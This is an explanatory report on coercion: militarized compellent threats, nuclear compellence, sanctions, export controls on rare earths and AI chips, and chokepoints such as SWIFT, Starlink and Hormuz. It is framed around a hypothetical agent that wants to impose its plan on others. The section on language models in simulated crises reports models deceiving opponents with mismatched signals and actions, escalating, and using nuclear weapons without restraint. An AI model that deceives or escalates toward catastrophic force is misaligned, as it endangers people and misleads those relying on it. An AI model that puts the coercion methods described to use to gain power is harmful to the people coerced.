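Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it did not. He counted a threat as successful if the target complied in full, and as a failure if the challenger had to take what it wanted by force, as the United States did after demanding in 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait.

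| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger had higher military spending than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

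The difference between stronger and weaker challengers doesn't show that weakness helps, because these data have the same selection problem as the records of disputes. The data also leave out threats without an explicit demand, so they miss whatever strong states obtain through hints. The success of shows of force fits the idea that costly actions make a threat more believable, although states may also be more likely to use such shows when they already intend to carry out the threat.

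Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that targets refuse partly to avoid a reputation for giving in. A challenger that understood this concern could compensate by demanding less or offering a payment, but he thinks military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate it. In the compliance condition, damage to the target's reputation raises V, what the target loses by conceding. Cebul and colleagues put more weight on r. They argue that if the challenger will return whatever the target does, refusing can't deter it, and the target may as well keep what it has for as long as possible.

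The main example in *Goliath's Curse* is the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and a new border to protect Leningrad. His negotiators pointed to islands on a map and asked about them one by one to find out how much Finland would give up. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. It ended up with more territory than it had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers.

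Strong states may also fail more often because they ask for more. In the model that Sechser presents in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the challenger doesn't know whether its target is weak or tough. It can make a small demand that either would accept or a large one that only a weak target would accept. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the target is tough, and the prize is worth 100:

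| | Weaker challenger | Stronger challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 50% | 60% |
| Cost of war to the challenger | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of war to a tough or weak target | 10 or 20 | 15 or 30 |
| Demand that both would accept | 60 | 75 |
| Demand that only a weak target would accept | 70 | 90 |
| Expected gain from the larger demand | 58 | 76 |

The weaker challenger makes the small demand and always succeeds. The stronger one makes the large demand, which fails 40 percent of the time, because it gains slightly more on average (76 rather than 75). A low success rate can therefore mean that a state is using its strength rather than wasting it. For an agent with a twenty-year plan, however, one extra unit may not justify a 40 percent chance of war.

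### Do nuclear weapons help compel?

Nuclear weapons can do more harm than anything else an agent could threaten, but the strength of a threat also depends on q − r, the amount by which refusing raises the chance of that harm. If a nuclear strike would do a country 1,000,000 units of harm and refusing a fishing demand raises the chance of a strike by 1 in 100,000, refusing adds an expected loss of only 10 units, which isn't enough to obtain a concession worth 30.

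*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that nuclear weapons are poor tools for compellence because they are of little use for conquest and using them as punishment would have severe consequences for the state that used them. It finds that nuclear states' compellent threats are no more likely to succeed than those of other states. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, an Arms Control Association review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, reports that nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time and states without nuclear weapons 32 percent. Nuclear states facing a target without such weapons succeeded only 16 percent of the time. These rates are all lower than those for comparable groups in the 2011 table, but the groups differ slightly, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed.

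The 20 percent success rate for nuclear states comes from only 10 successes in about 50 threats. Six more successes would have brought their rate level with that of other states. The data are therefore good evidence against a large nuclear advantage but can't rule out a small one.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and reached a very different conclusion, that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter based on 52 pairings of states, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. His explanation is that a state with nuclear superiority is willing to run a greater risk of war because it expects to suffer less than its opponent.

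One objection is that a government that would lose most of its cities would take little comfort in having fewer dead than its enemy. Charles Glaser argued along these lines in a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on diplomacy and security. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed Kroenig's data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack seemed to matter more than its size. They warned against strong conclusions because the sample is small and the results change with the statistical model.

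Both findings could be partly right, since Kroenig compares nuclear states with each other while many of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases involve targets without nuclear weapons. An arsenal might do little to coerce a small country but still affect a confrontation between two superpowers. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises follow different logics, which would help explain why studies have found no effect, a limited effect or a substantial one.

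The counts also depend on which state is treated as the challenger. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it could be the United States, which demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, or the Soviet Union, which had put them in Cuba. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* used this crisis to question whether some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings rest on arbitrary choices. He also pointed out that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so nuclear states may differ from others in ways that affect their success.

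Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides of the debate neglect selection, the fact that states can often choose whether to enter a crisis. When they have that choice, nobody can predict the winner beforehand. But a surprise threat gives the target no chance to avoid the crisis, so a large nuclear advantage should matter more. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent.

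A nuclear arsenal does not seem to give an agent a general ability to make other states do what it wants. It can deter an attack, however, and nuclear retaliation remains a serious barrier to anyone trying to dominate the world.

### Language models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

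On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two didn't have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program showed them to the models as descriptions without numbers or a ranking. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and it told only that side that this was an accident.

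Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some models sometimes reduced the level of violence. When both sides had made themselves credible, conflict sped up. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but Payne found no sign that a taboo held the models back from using nuclear weapons. The models also tried to deceive each other, and one reasoned that its opponent might mistake a signal for weakness, "which we can exploit".

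Deadlines made a large difference to who won:

| Model | Wins against the other models | Win rate without a deadline | Win rate with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 0% | 75% |

Gemini 3 Flash won 4 of its 12 games. The dramatic percentages in the table come from only a few games. Judging by the totals, Claude's perfect record covers six games and GPT-5.2's 0% covers four. The percentages are better evidence that a model's behaviour can change with the scenario than that one model is a better strategist than another.

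The design may also have made compliance less likely. The models moved simultaneously, so each had to choose its action before seeing whether the other had given way that turn. Every game also produced a winner. A real government that backs down may keep most of what it values, but a player in a game may have little reason to accept a safe defeat. All the players were models, so the games can't show whether people in the same position would have been more willing to yield. Payne says such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

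An earlier study by Rivera and colleagues, published in 2024, found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. Payne also cites Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of models with human experts, which he says found the models significantly more aggressive. His reading is stronger than the MINT Lab's summary, in which the models and experts behaved much alike on average.

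*AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) reports similar exercises with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, in which even models aware of the risks could be drawn into a spiral of move and countermove. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because he used only a few scenarios. He worries most that if AI systems exchange dozens of moves a day, leaders may not have time to notice that the other side has offered to stop.

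Automating a threat could make it more believable. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats seemed to gain credibility because people had less control over them. Such automation raises q in the compliance condition. It may also raise r, because a system that fires without waiting for a person could mistakenly fire on a country that has complied.

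## Economic leverage: withholding trade, money and materials

Economic leverage is the ability to harm or benefit others through trade, finance or supply. It lets an agent put pressure on people its ships can't reach. A fishing company that does not fear the agent's patrol ships, for example, may still need the agent's fuel, loans or customers. But the agent usually loses something too when it cuts off a customer, and the customer can look for another supplier.

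### Buying, rewarding and withholding

An agent can spend its wealth on what its plan needs, such as satellites, ships and crews. The sellers don't have to agree with the plan or even know about it. Buying works badly when production is slow, as with interceptor missiles, and large purchases push up prices. If the agent buys trawlers to scrap them, each remaining trawler becomes more valuable and its owner demands a higher price.

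An agent can also use its wealth to reward others for cooperating, or to back up a threat to withhold something they rely on. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) treats rewards and threats as two ways to widen the gap between the target's position if it complies and its position if it refuses. A reward improves the first position, and a threat worsens the second. As with threats of force, that gap is the most the agent can demand.

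An agent has to pay a reward to everyone who complies but carry out a threat only against those who refuse, so threats can cost it less when most targets give in. Suppose the agent wants 100 harbour towns to close their ports, which would cost each town 30 a year. It could offer each town 35, which would cost it 3,500 if they all accepted. Or it could threaten to stop buying a town's other products, which would cost the town 40 and the agent 20. If 90 towns give in and the agent carries out its threat against the other ten, it loses only 200.

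However, a town that expects another threat has much more reason to find new buyers in advance than one that receives payments. Clayton and colleagues make the same point about firms choosing what to produce. This difference favours payments over threats in a plan that has to last twenty years.

Withholding money can be as effective as withholding goods. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened not to support Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under attack. Britain had no other source of dollars that could arrive in time, so it agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal.

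An agent can also combine threats. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2023), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, regard this as the source of a dominant country's economic power. If a town would lose 12 without the agent's fuel, 10 without its loans and 15 without its customers, no single threat will persuade it to accept a cost of 30. All three together will, because the losses add up to 37.

### Hirschman's account of dependence

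The economist Albert Hirschman, who had escaped from Nazi-occupied Europe, published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945. He wanted to explain how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the war. Both sides gain from trade, so both lose if it ends, but they rarely lose equally. The side that would lose less can threaten to walk away. In symbols:

leverage of A over B = L_B − L_A

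Here L_B is what B would lose if the relationship ended, and L_A is what A would lose, each as a share of that party's own economy. In 1938, Germany bought 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 percent of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for only about 1 percent of Germany's trade in each direction.

These shares are only a rough guide, because they don't show how much each side would still lose after finding other partners. According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), Hirschman held that a country's dependence depends on how well it could replace its suppliers and customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, summarises his view that a large state can also deliberately make smaller partners dependent by drawing trade towards them, and later exploit that dependence.

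The difference between the two sides' losses doesn't fully determine whether a threat works. If carrying out A's threat would make B lose 50 and A lose 10, A's leverage is 40. It is also 40 if B would lose 90 and A 50, but then the threat would do B much more harm, and A is much less likely to carry it out. In both cases, B will still refuse a demand if complying would make it lose 100.

The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports their finding that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than its economy's size would suggest. They also found that countries negotiate with each other more when one gains power over the other. More talks do not necessarily mean more concessions, so this is better evidence that governments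 notice economic leverage than that they give in to it.

### Why the last part of a market matters so much

Suppose a shipyard spends a fixed sum on engine parts from several suppliers whose products are similar but not identical. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the shipyard can switch between them. If σ is 3 and one supplier's price rises 1 percent relative to the others, the quantity the shipyard buys from that supplier falls by about 3 percent relative to what it buys from the others.

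If a supplier with share s of the shipyard's spending withdraws, the shipyard moves its money to the others. Its effective supply, which takes account of how well the other parts suit its needs, falls by

loss = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

With an elasticity of 3, the exponent is one half, and the loss is 1 − √(1 − s). The table also gives the loss for two other elasticities, which Clayton and colleagues use for goods and for financial services:

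| Share of the supplier that withdraws | Loss at 6 (goods) | Loss at 3 | Loss at 1.78 (finance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 23% | 48% |
| 50% | 13% | 29% | 59% |
| 80% | 28% | 55% | 87% |
| 90% | 37% | 68% | 95% |

At an elasticity of 3, a supplier that grows from 40 to 50 percent of the market adds about 7 points to the loss it can cause. Growing from 80 to 90 percent adds about 13, because the shipyard has few other suppliers left.

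The pattern reverses when the elasticity is below 2. In the last column, going from a 40 to a 50 percent share adds more than going from 80 to 90, because a buyer that has already lost 87 percent of its supply has little more to lose. Clayton and colleagues avoid this ceiling by measuring how much the input's cost rises. For finance, losing a supplier with an 80 percent share makes the input about 8 times as expensive, and losing one with a 90 percent share makes it about 19 times as expensive. Near-monopoly therefore matters on either measure when buyers can switch fairly easily, but a supplier with 40 percent can already do a great deal of damage when they can't.

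The formula comes from *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) and depends on several assumptions. The target is too small to affect world prices, so it can buy more from the remaining suppliers without paying higher prices. It has time to rearrange all its purchases. Only the dominant country (the hegemon) can cut off exports, so the target can't retaliate. The hegemon always punishes refusal and never punishes compliance, so q is 1 and r is 0 in the compliance condition for threats.

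Real losses could be much larger in the first months, since a supplier with 10 percent of a market can't suddenly serve all of it. They could be smaller after ten years, when new suppliers have had time to build factories. Some inputs have no substitute. A car maker that lacks only the magnets for its motors can't finish the car, even if magnets are a small share of its costs.

Clayton and colleagues used 2019 trade data to estimate what various countries would lose if the United States or China cut them off. Almost all of China's power came from manufactured goods, while finance was an important source of American power. Their chart for China shows the countries it covers losing up to about 8 percent of the profits of firms that make final goods. Those profits are a fifth of national income in the model, so the largest loss is about 1.6 percent of income, which many governments would accept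 rather than give up something they cared about. The estimates also lump most goods together, which Clayton and colleagues acknowledge can hide China's control of particular materials such as rare earths.

By the same formula, a target that relies on a near-monopoly can make a cut-off much less harmful by buying just 20 percent of the input elsewhere instead of 10 percent. But when every country builds its own alternative, they all lose the savings that came from sharing one large supplier. In the model, a hegemon can do better by binding itself to coerce less, since other countries then stay in its network. The fishing agent has a similar reason to promise that it will use its control of fuel only to enforce the ban.

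### How often sanctions work

In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the best-known count of sanctions, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg judged 70 of 204 attempts successful, or 34 percent. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A partial concession that sanctions did a good deal to bring about therefore counts (3 × 3), but a complete change of policy that sanctions hardly affected does not (4 × 2).

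The success rate depended heavily on the aim:

| Aim | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democracy | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 21% |

In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which counted sanctions as successful in 40 of 115 cases. He accepted only five of those successes, or about 4 percent of all the cases. Of the other 35, he thought military force had settled 18, found no sign in eight that the target had conceded, classed six as ordinary trade disputes and considered three too unclear to judge.

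Most of the gap between the 34 and 4 percent success rates comes from the question each side asked. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force. Elliott replied that governments normally combine them with other kinds of pressure. If sanctions and a naval blockade together make a government give way, Hufbauer and colleagues may record a success where Pape records none. The higher figure is therefore more useful to an agent that has a navy, and Pape's to one that doesn't.

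Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced the much larger Global Sanctions Data Base in 2020, with 729 sanctions from 1950 to 2016. They found that the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell. Over the same decades, governments increasingly used sanctions to promote democracy and human rights. These aims are ambitious, which may partly explain the fall. Its success ratings rely largely on what governments and the press say about each case. A government whose sanctions hurt its own exporters has a reason to call them a success, so these rates may be too high.

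Like the records of military disputes, these counts can miss targets that gave in early. If 40 of 100 targets give in to a threat of sanctions and 15 of the other 60 give in after the agent imposes them, the imposed sanctions have a success rate of 25 percent, although the agent got its way 55 times. Daniel Drezner found evidence of this in 2003, when he examined American pressure over trade, labour and environmental disputes. Many ended at the threat stage, and those produced larger concessions than the ones that went on to sanctions.

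*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) summarises Baldwin as arguing that, because targets almost never comply in full, sanctions should be judged against the alternatives and against what would have happened without them. Suppose sanctions cost the agent 5 and have a 30 percent chance of achieving its goal, while an invasion costs 100 and has a 60 percent chance. Even though the sanctions usually fail, they are the better choice unless the goal is worth more than about 317 on the same scale.

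The 51 percent rate for modest demands probably doesn't apply to the fishing ban. A country with a few dozen boats might see the ban as a modest change, but Norway or Iceland would not.

### China's controls on rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into strong magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

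China has introduced its controls on these and other critical minerals in several steps. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) give the position at the end of November 2026:

| Introduced | Measure | Latest state |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | China has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, but sellers still need licences and can't supply the US military |
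| April 2025 | Case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, some technologies, and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | China has suspended these until 10 January 2027 |

The main source for the claim that the April 2025 licences remain in force is a Global Rift article with no named author. The claim is consistent with the other accounts, which describe China as suspending its later additions rather than abolishing its licensing system.

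Outsiders have to infer much of China's intent from when it imposed the controls. The 2024 ban followed new American limits on chip exports, and the April licensing requirements followed President Trump's tariffs. The October controls came three weeks before he met President Xi in Busan, South Korea. There the United States agreed to halve a 20 percent tariff and to suspend for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China paused its October controls and promised to buy American soybeans again.

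The costs were very unequal, as Hirschman's account would require. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked parts. China earns only about $3 billion a year from magnet exports, less than 0.1 percent of its total exports. It will lose more later if customers find other suppliers.

Some buyers got around the controls. After China banned antimony sales to the United States, American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped. Reuters reported that these imports between December 2024 and April 2025 nearly matched or exceeded the total for the previous three years. This suggests that some Chinese material was reaching the United States through third countries.

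Countries have been slower to replace Chinese rare earths. China restricted rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010, and Japan then helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer. Miners outside China have since gained a large share of the market, but refining has remained almost entirely Chinese. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Without such a guarantee, China could lower its prices and ruin a new competitor.

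The market-share formula gives a sense of how much new refineries could reduce the loss from a cut-off. With an elasticity of 3, a country that gets 91 percent of its refined rare earths from China would lose 70 percent of its effective supply if China stopped selling to it. If new refineries lowered that share to 80 percent, the loss would be 55 percent. Nobody knows the true elasticity for these metals, and for some magnets it may be close to zero in the short run.

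China's controls seem to have won concessions, but not a lasting settlement. In November 2026 China and the United States extended their truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just urged China to carry out its Busan promises in full, and the US trade representative complained specifically about rare earths. VOA reported that later that month the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Hufbauer and colleagues would probably count the case as at least a partial success, while Pape would exclude it as a trade dispute.

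China may find the controls more useful for deterring new American restrictions than for removing old ones. As long as it requires licences, it can also delay particular shipments without announcing a new policy.

### American controls on AI chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 to limit Chinese progress in AI and its military uses. It did not offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions, so they are closer to denying an opponent weapons than to coercion. Judging whether they work therefore requires estimating how much computing capacity China would have had without them, rather than counting concessions.

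The rules have also cost American firms money. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, wrote off $4.5 billion in the spring of 2025 after Washington tightened them. Chinese firms have had to make do with fewer and weaker chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Smuggling has reduced the effect by an uncertain amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Renting chips abroad was easier and appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies.

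In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Chips in a data centre anywhere in the world now need an American licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An Nvidia H200 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to tell how well BIS can enforce it. A data centre may not know who ultimately owns its customer, and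 BIS has to rely on sellers to ask.

Meanwhile, Washington had relaxed its controls on direct sales. In January 2026, it began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell the H200 to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff and a limit of half the quantity sold to American customers. Supporters of the change argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. Their reasoning fits Hirschman's view that a supplier cannot gain much by threatening to leave unless the customer depends on it.

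In July, a senior US official told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without saying why or for how long.

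China's own government has also restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts similar behavior. In the model, a government that expects a foreign supplier to use its position as a threat limits purchases from that supplier and supports a domestic alternative, even if its companies have to use worse products for a while.

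How much worse depends on how quickly China can expand its own production. US officials estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though its output may have grown considerably since. *Artificial Intelligence* calls concentrated control of the inputs to such a technology a durable form of economic power. The rare-earth refineries support that view, but the unused H200s suggest that this power can be less durable when the target is a large country willing to bear the cost of replacing its supplier.

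Washington can't gain much by threatening to withhold H200 chips that Beijing is already refusing. It has more leverage from withholding the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips, as long as China can't buy or build a close substitute.

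## Control over infrastructure

An agent that controls a port, a payment network or a satellite system can interfere with dealings between other parties, because they need that system to reach each other. By contrast, a supplier such as ASML can refuse to sell to China but can't stop China from buying from somebody else.

Suppose the fishing agent runs the satellite network that most trawlers use for communication. It can use the network to direct its own patrol ships and to track the trawlers, since every terminal reports its position. It can also deny service to captains who break the ban, and it can set rules, for example by connecting only boats that report their catch. These uses sometimes conflict. If the agent cuts off every captain who breaks the ban, it can no longer track their boats.

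Several agents often share control over such a network. The owner collects the profits and can sell the network. A government with legal authority can order the owner to act. Whoever has physical possession of a ground station can guard or wreck it. An engineer with technical access can switch off a terminal in seconds, whatever the owner or the government wants. A court might reverse the engineer's decision, but doing so would probably take weeks.

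### Why networks form hubs

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that some states can coerce others because they have authority over the hubs of networks that everyone uses. Businesses created most of these hubs without intending to help any government. Hubs form because new members tend to connect to members that already have many connections, a service becomes more useful as more people join it, and running everything through one centre is cheaper.

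A hub reduces the number of links needed for many banks to pay each other. Connecting every pair of n banks directly takes n(n − 1)/2 links, while connecting each bank to a hub takes only n. Ten banks need 45 direct links or 10 links to a hub, and 1,000 banks need 499,500 direct links or 1,000 links to a hub.

If ten banks send all their payments to one another through a single hub, whoever controls the hub can see the payments between all 45 pairs of banks. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The hub's controller can also shut a bank out, which they call the chokepoint effect. A bank that is shut out loses all nine of its partners, whereas it would lose only one if another bank stopped dealing with it.

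A better hub may still fail to attract any banks. Suppose each of ten banks gains 1 a year for every other bank it can reach. The old hub charges 2 a year, a new one charges 1, and no bank uses both. A bank that moves alone saves 1 but can't reach any of the others. Moving leaves a bank better off only if at least five of the other nine move too. Banks that can cheaply join both hubs don't have this problem, so a new hub may do better as a backup than as a replacement.

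According to Farrell and Newman, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over a hub to use it in this way, as well as domestic institutions that can make the hub's operators cooperate. In 2019, they thought the United States could obtain information from internet companies but had no institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off. Privacy laws in Europe limited how much data European governments could get. When hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

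Earlier writers such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected networks to become less lopsided as members filled in the missing connections. Farrell and Newman's two cases, financial messaging and the internet, are evidence against this, because people had seen both as decentralised. But two cases in which hubs formed can't show how often hubs give a government useful leverage. Farrell and Newman also exclude commodity markets with many sellers and no shared infrastructure, and they accept that networks may change in the long run. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and Germany responded by developing wireless.

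### Banks and SWIFT

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but doesn't hold or move the money. In the early 1970s, the New York bank that later became Citibank was building its own messaging system. Other banks worried about depending on a competitor, so a group of American and European banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. Nearly all of the banks came to depend on this new hub, which by 2016 served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

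SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so it has to obey Belgian and European Union law. It also kept copies of its records at a data centre in Virginia. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain some of these records and search them for payments to terrorists. Most of the banks involved didn't know about the programme until journalists revealed it in 2006.

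In 2012, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks that were under European sanctions. It let most of them reconnect in 2016, after Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and threatened to penalise even foreign firms with no American presence. The EU forbade European companies to comply, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway.

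Farrell and Newman expected that the United States and its allies could exclude others from financial messaging "so long as they agree". SWIFT's suspension of Iranian banks in 2018 suggests that one of them can sometimes do it alone. Europe had legal authority over SWIFT, but Washington could threaten SWIFT's member banks, which needed access to dollars.

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, followed in June. Gazprombank stayed connected because European countries were still buying Russian gas through it. An agent that depends on some of the traffic through a hub can't easily cut off everyone it wants to punish.

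Russian companies moved payments to banks that were still connected and did more trade in yuan and roubles. Russia's central bank had started its own messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians first talked about disconnecting the country. Replacing the messages turned out to be easier than finding foreign banks willing to act on them. When the United States threatened in late 2023 to punish foreign banks that helped Russia's war industry, many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments.

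It is hard to say how much harm losing access to SWIFT did by itself, because Western governments also froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves and restricted trade, and Iran faced an oil embargo at the same time.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's armed forces have relied on it for communications and drones since 2022. American sanctions forbid sales to Russia, but Russian troops obtained terminals anyway and mounted some of them on attack drones.

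In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a list of approved Starlink terminals, and SpaceX blocked the rest. Russian troops still had their terminals, but these were useless without permission to connect. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that the troops' command and control had collapsed (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*), though a Russian military blog replied that the radios still worked.

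In The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, one Ukrainian commander said Russian assaults had slowed, while others had noticed no change. A drone operator expected the block to help for only a few weeks. The block also cut off some Ukrainian units whose terminals weren't yet on the list. One officer lost contact with two combat positions until her unit brought in another system.

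Ukraine also had trouble with access that October. On the 14th, terminals using Starshield, the military version of the service, began to lose their connection on fast-moving drones. By the next day they worked only at speeds up to about 160 km/h, according to a Ukrainian defence official quoted in Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). The limit interfered with strikes on Russian supply lines and slowed the drones Ukraine uses to shoot down other drones. A speed limit denies access selectively, since a command post can stay online while a drone loses its link.

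Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility:

- Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, but they didn't say who gave it. A senior American official denied that the president had made any such request.
- Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any limits.
- According to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026), sources told Axios that the administration had nothing to do with it.
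- The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk himself had ordered the restrictions.

On 22 October, President Trump announced that Musk had restored Ukraine's access to Starshield. The next day, a source in Ukraine's defence ministry said terminals were still losing their signal at 161 km/h (The Brussels Times, *Ukraine still reports issues with Starshield, despite Trump announcing restoration of access*).

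The restrictions came while Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. If someone meant them as coercion, the threat was odd, because Ukraine couldn't be sure who was making it or what would end it. That uncertainty may have suited whoever gave the order, but it also makes bargaining difficult and gives any country that relies on a foreign network a reason to find a second one.

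### The Strait of Hormuz

Before 2026, about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. At the narrowest point, both usual shipping lanes lie in Omani waters (The Maritime Executive, *Vessels Now Keeping to Omani Waters in Straits of Hormuz Traffic Scheme*, 2025). Iran therefore has no ordinary legal authority over ships there, but its drones, missiles and small boats can reach them.

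When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed to hostile ships. The US Navy later blockaded Iran's trade. By late April, hardly any ships were crossing. Those with visible tracking signals used a northern route approved by Tehran, according to *Dual Hormuz Blockade Cuts Ship Transits to Near Zero* (Prem and Lee, 2026). A June agreement broke down within weeks. Iran resumed its attacks, and the United States restored its blockade in July.

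How closed the strait was that autumn depends on what one counts. The table combines figures from Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026), International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* and the same outlet's *Strait of Hormuz Remains Severely Restricted as Tanker Attacks Continue*:

| Measure | Before the war | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
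| Ships crossing per day | 138 | About 32 with US help, 22–25 November |
| Crossings per day visible to one tracking service | 84.8 | 5.4, last week of November |
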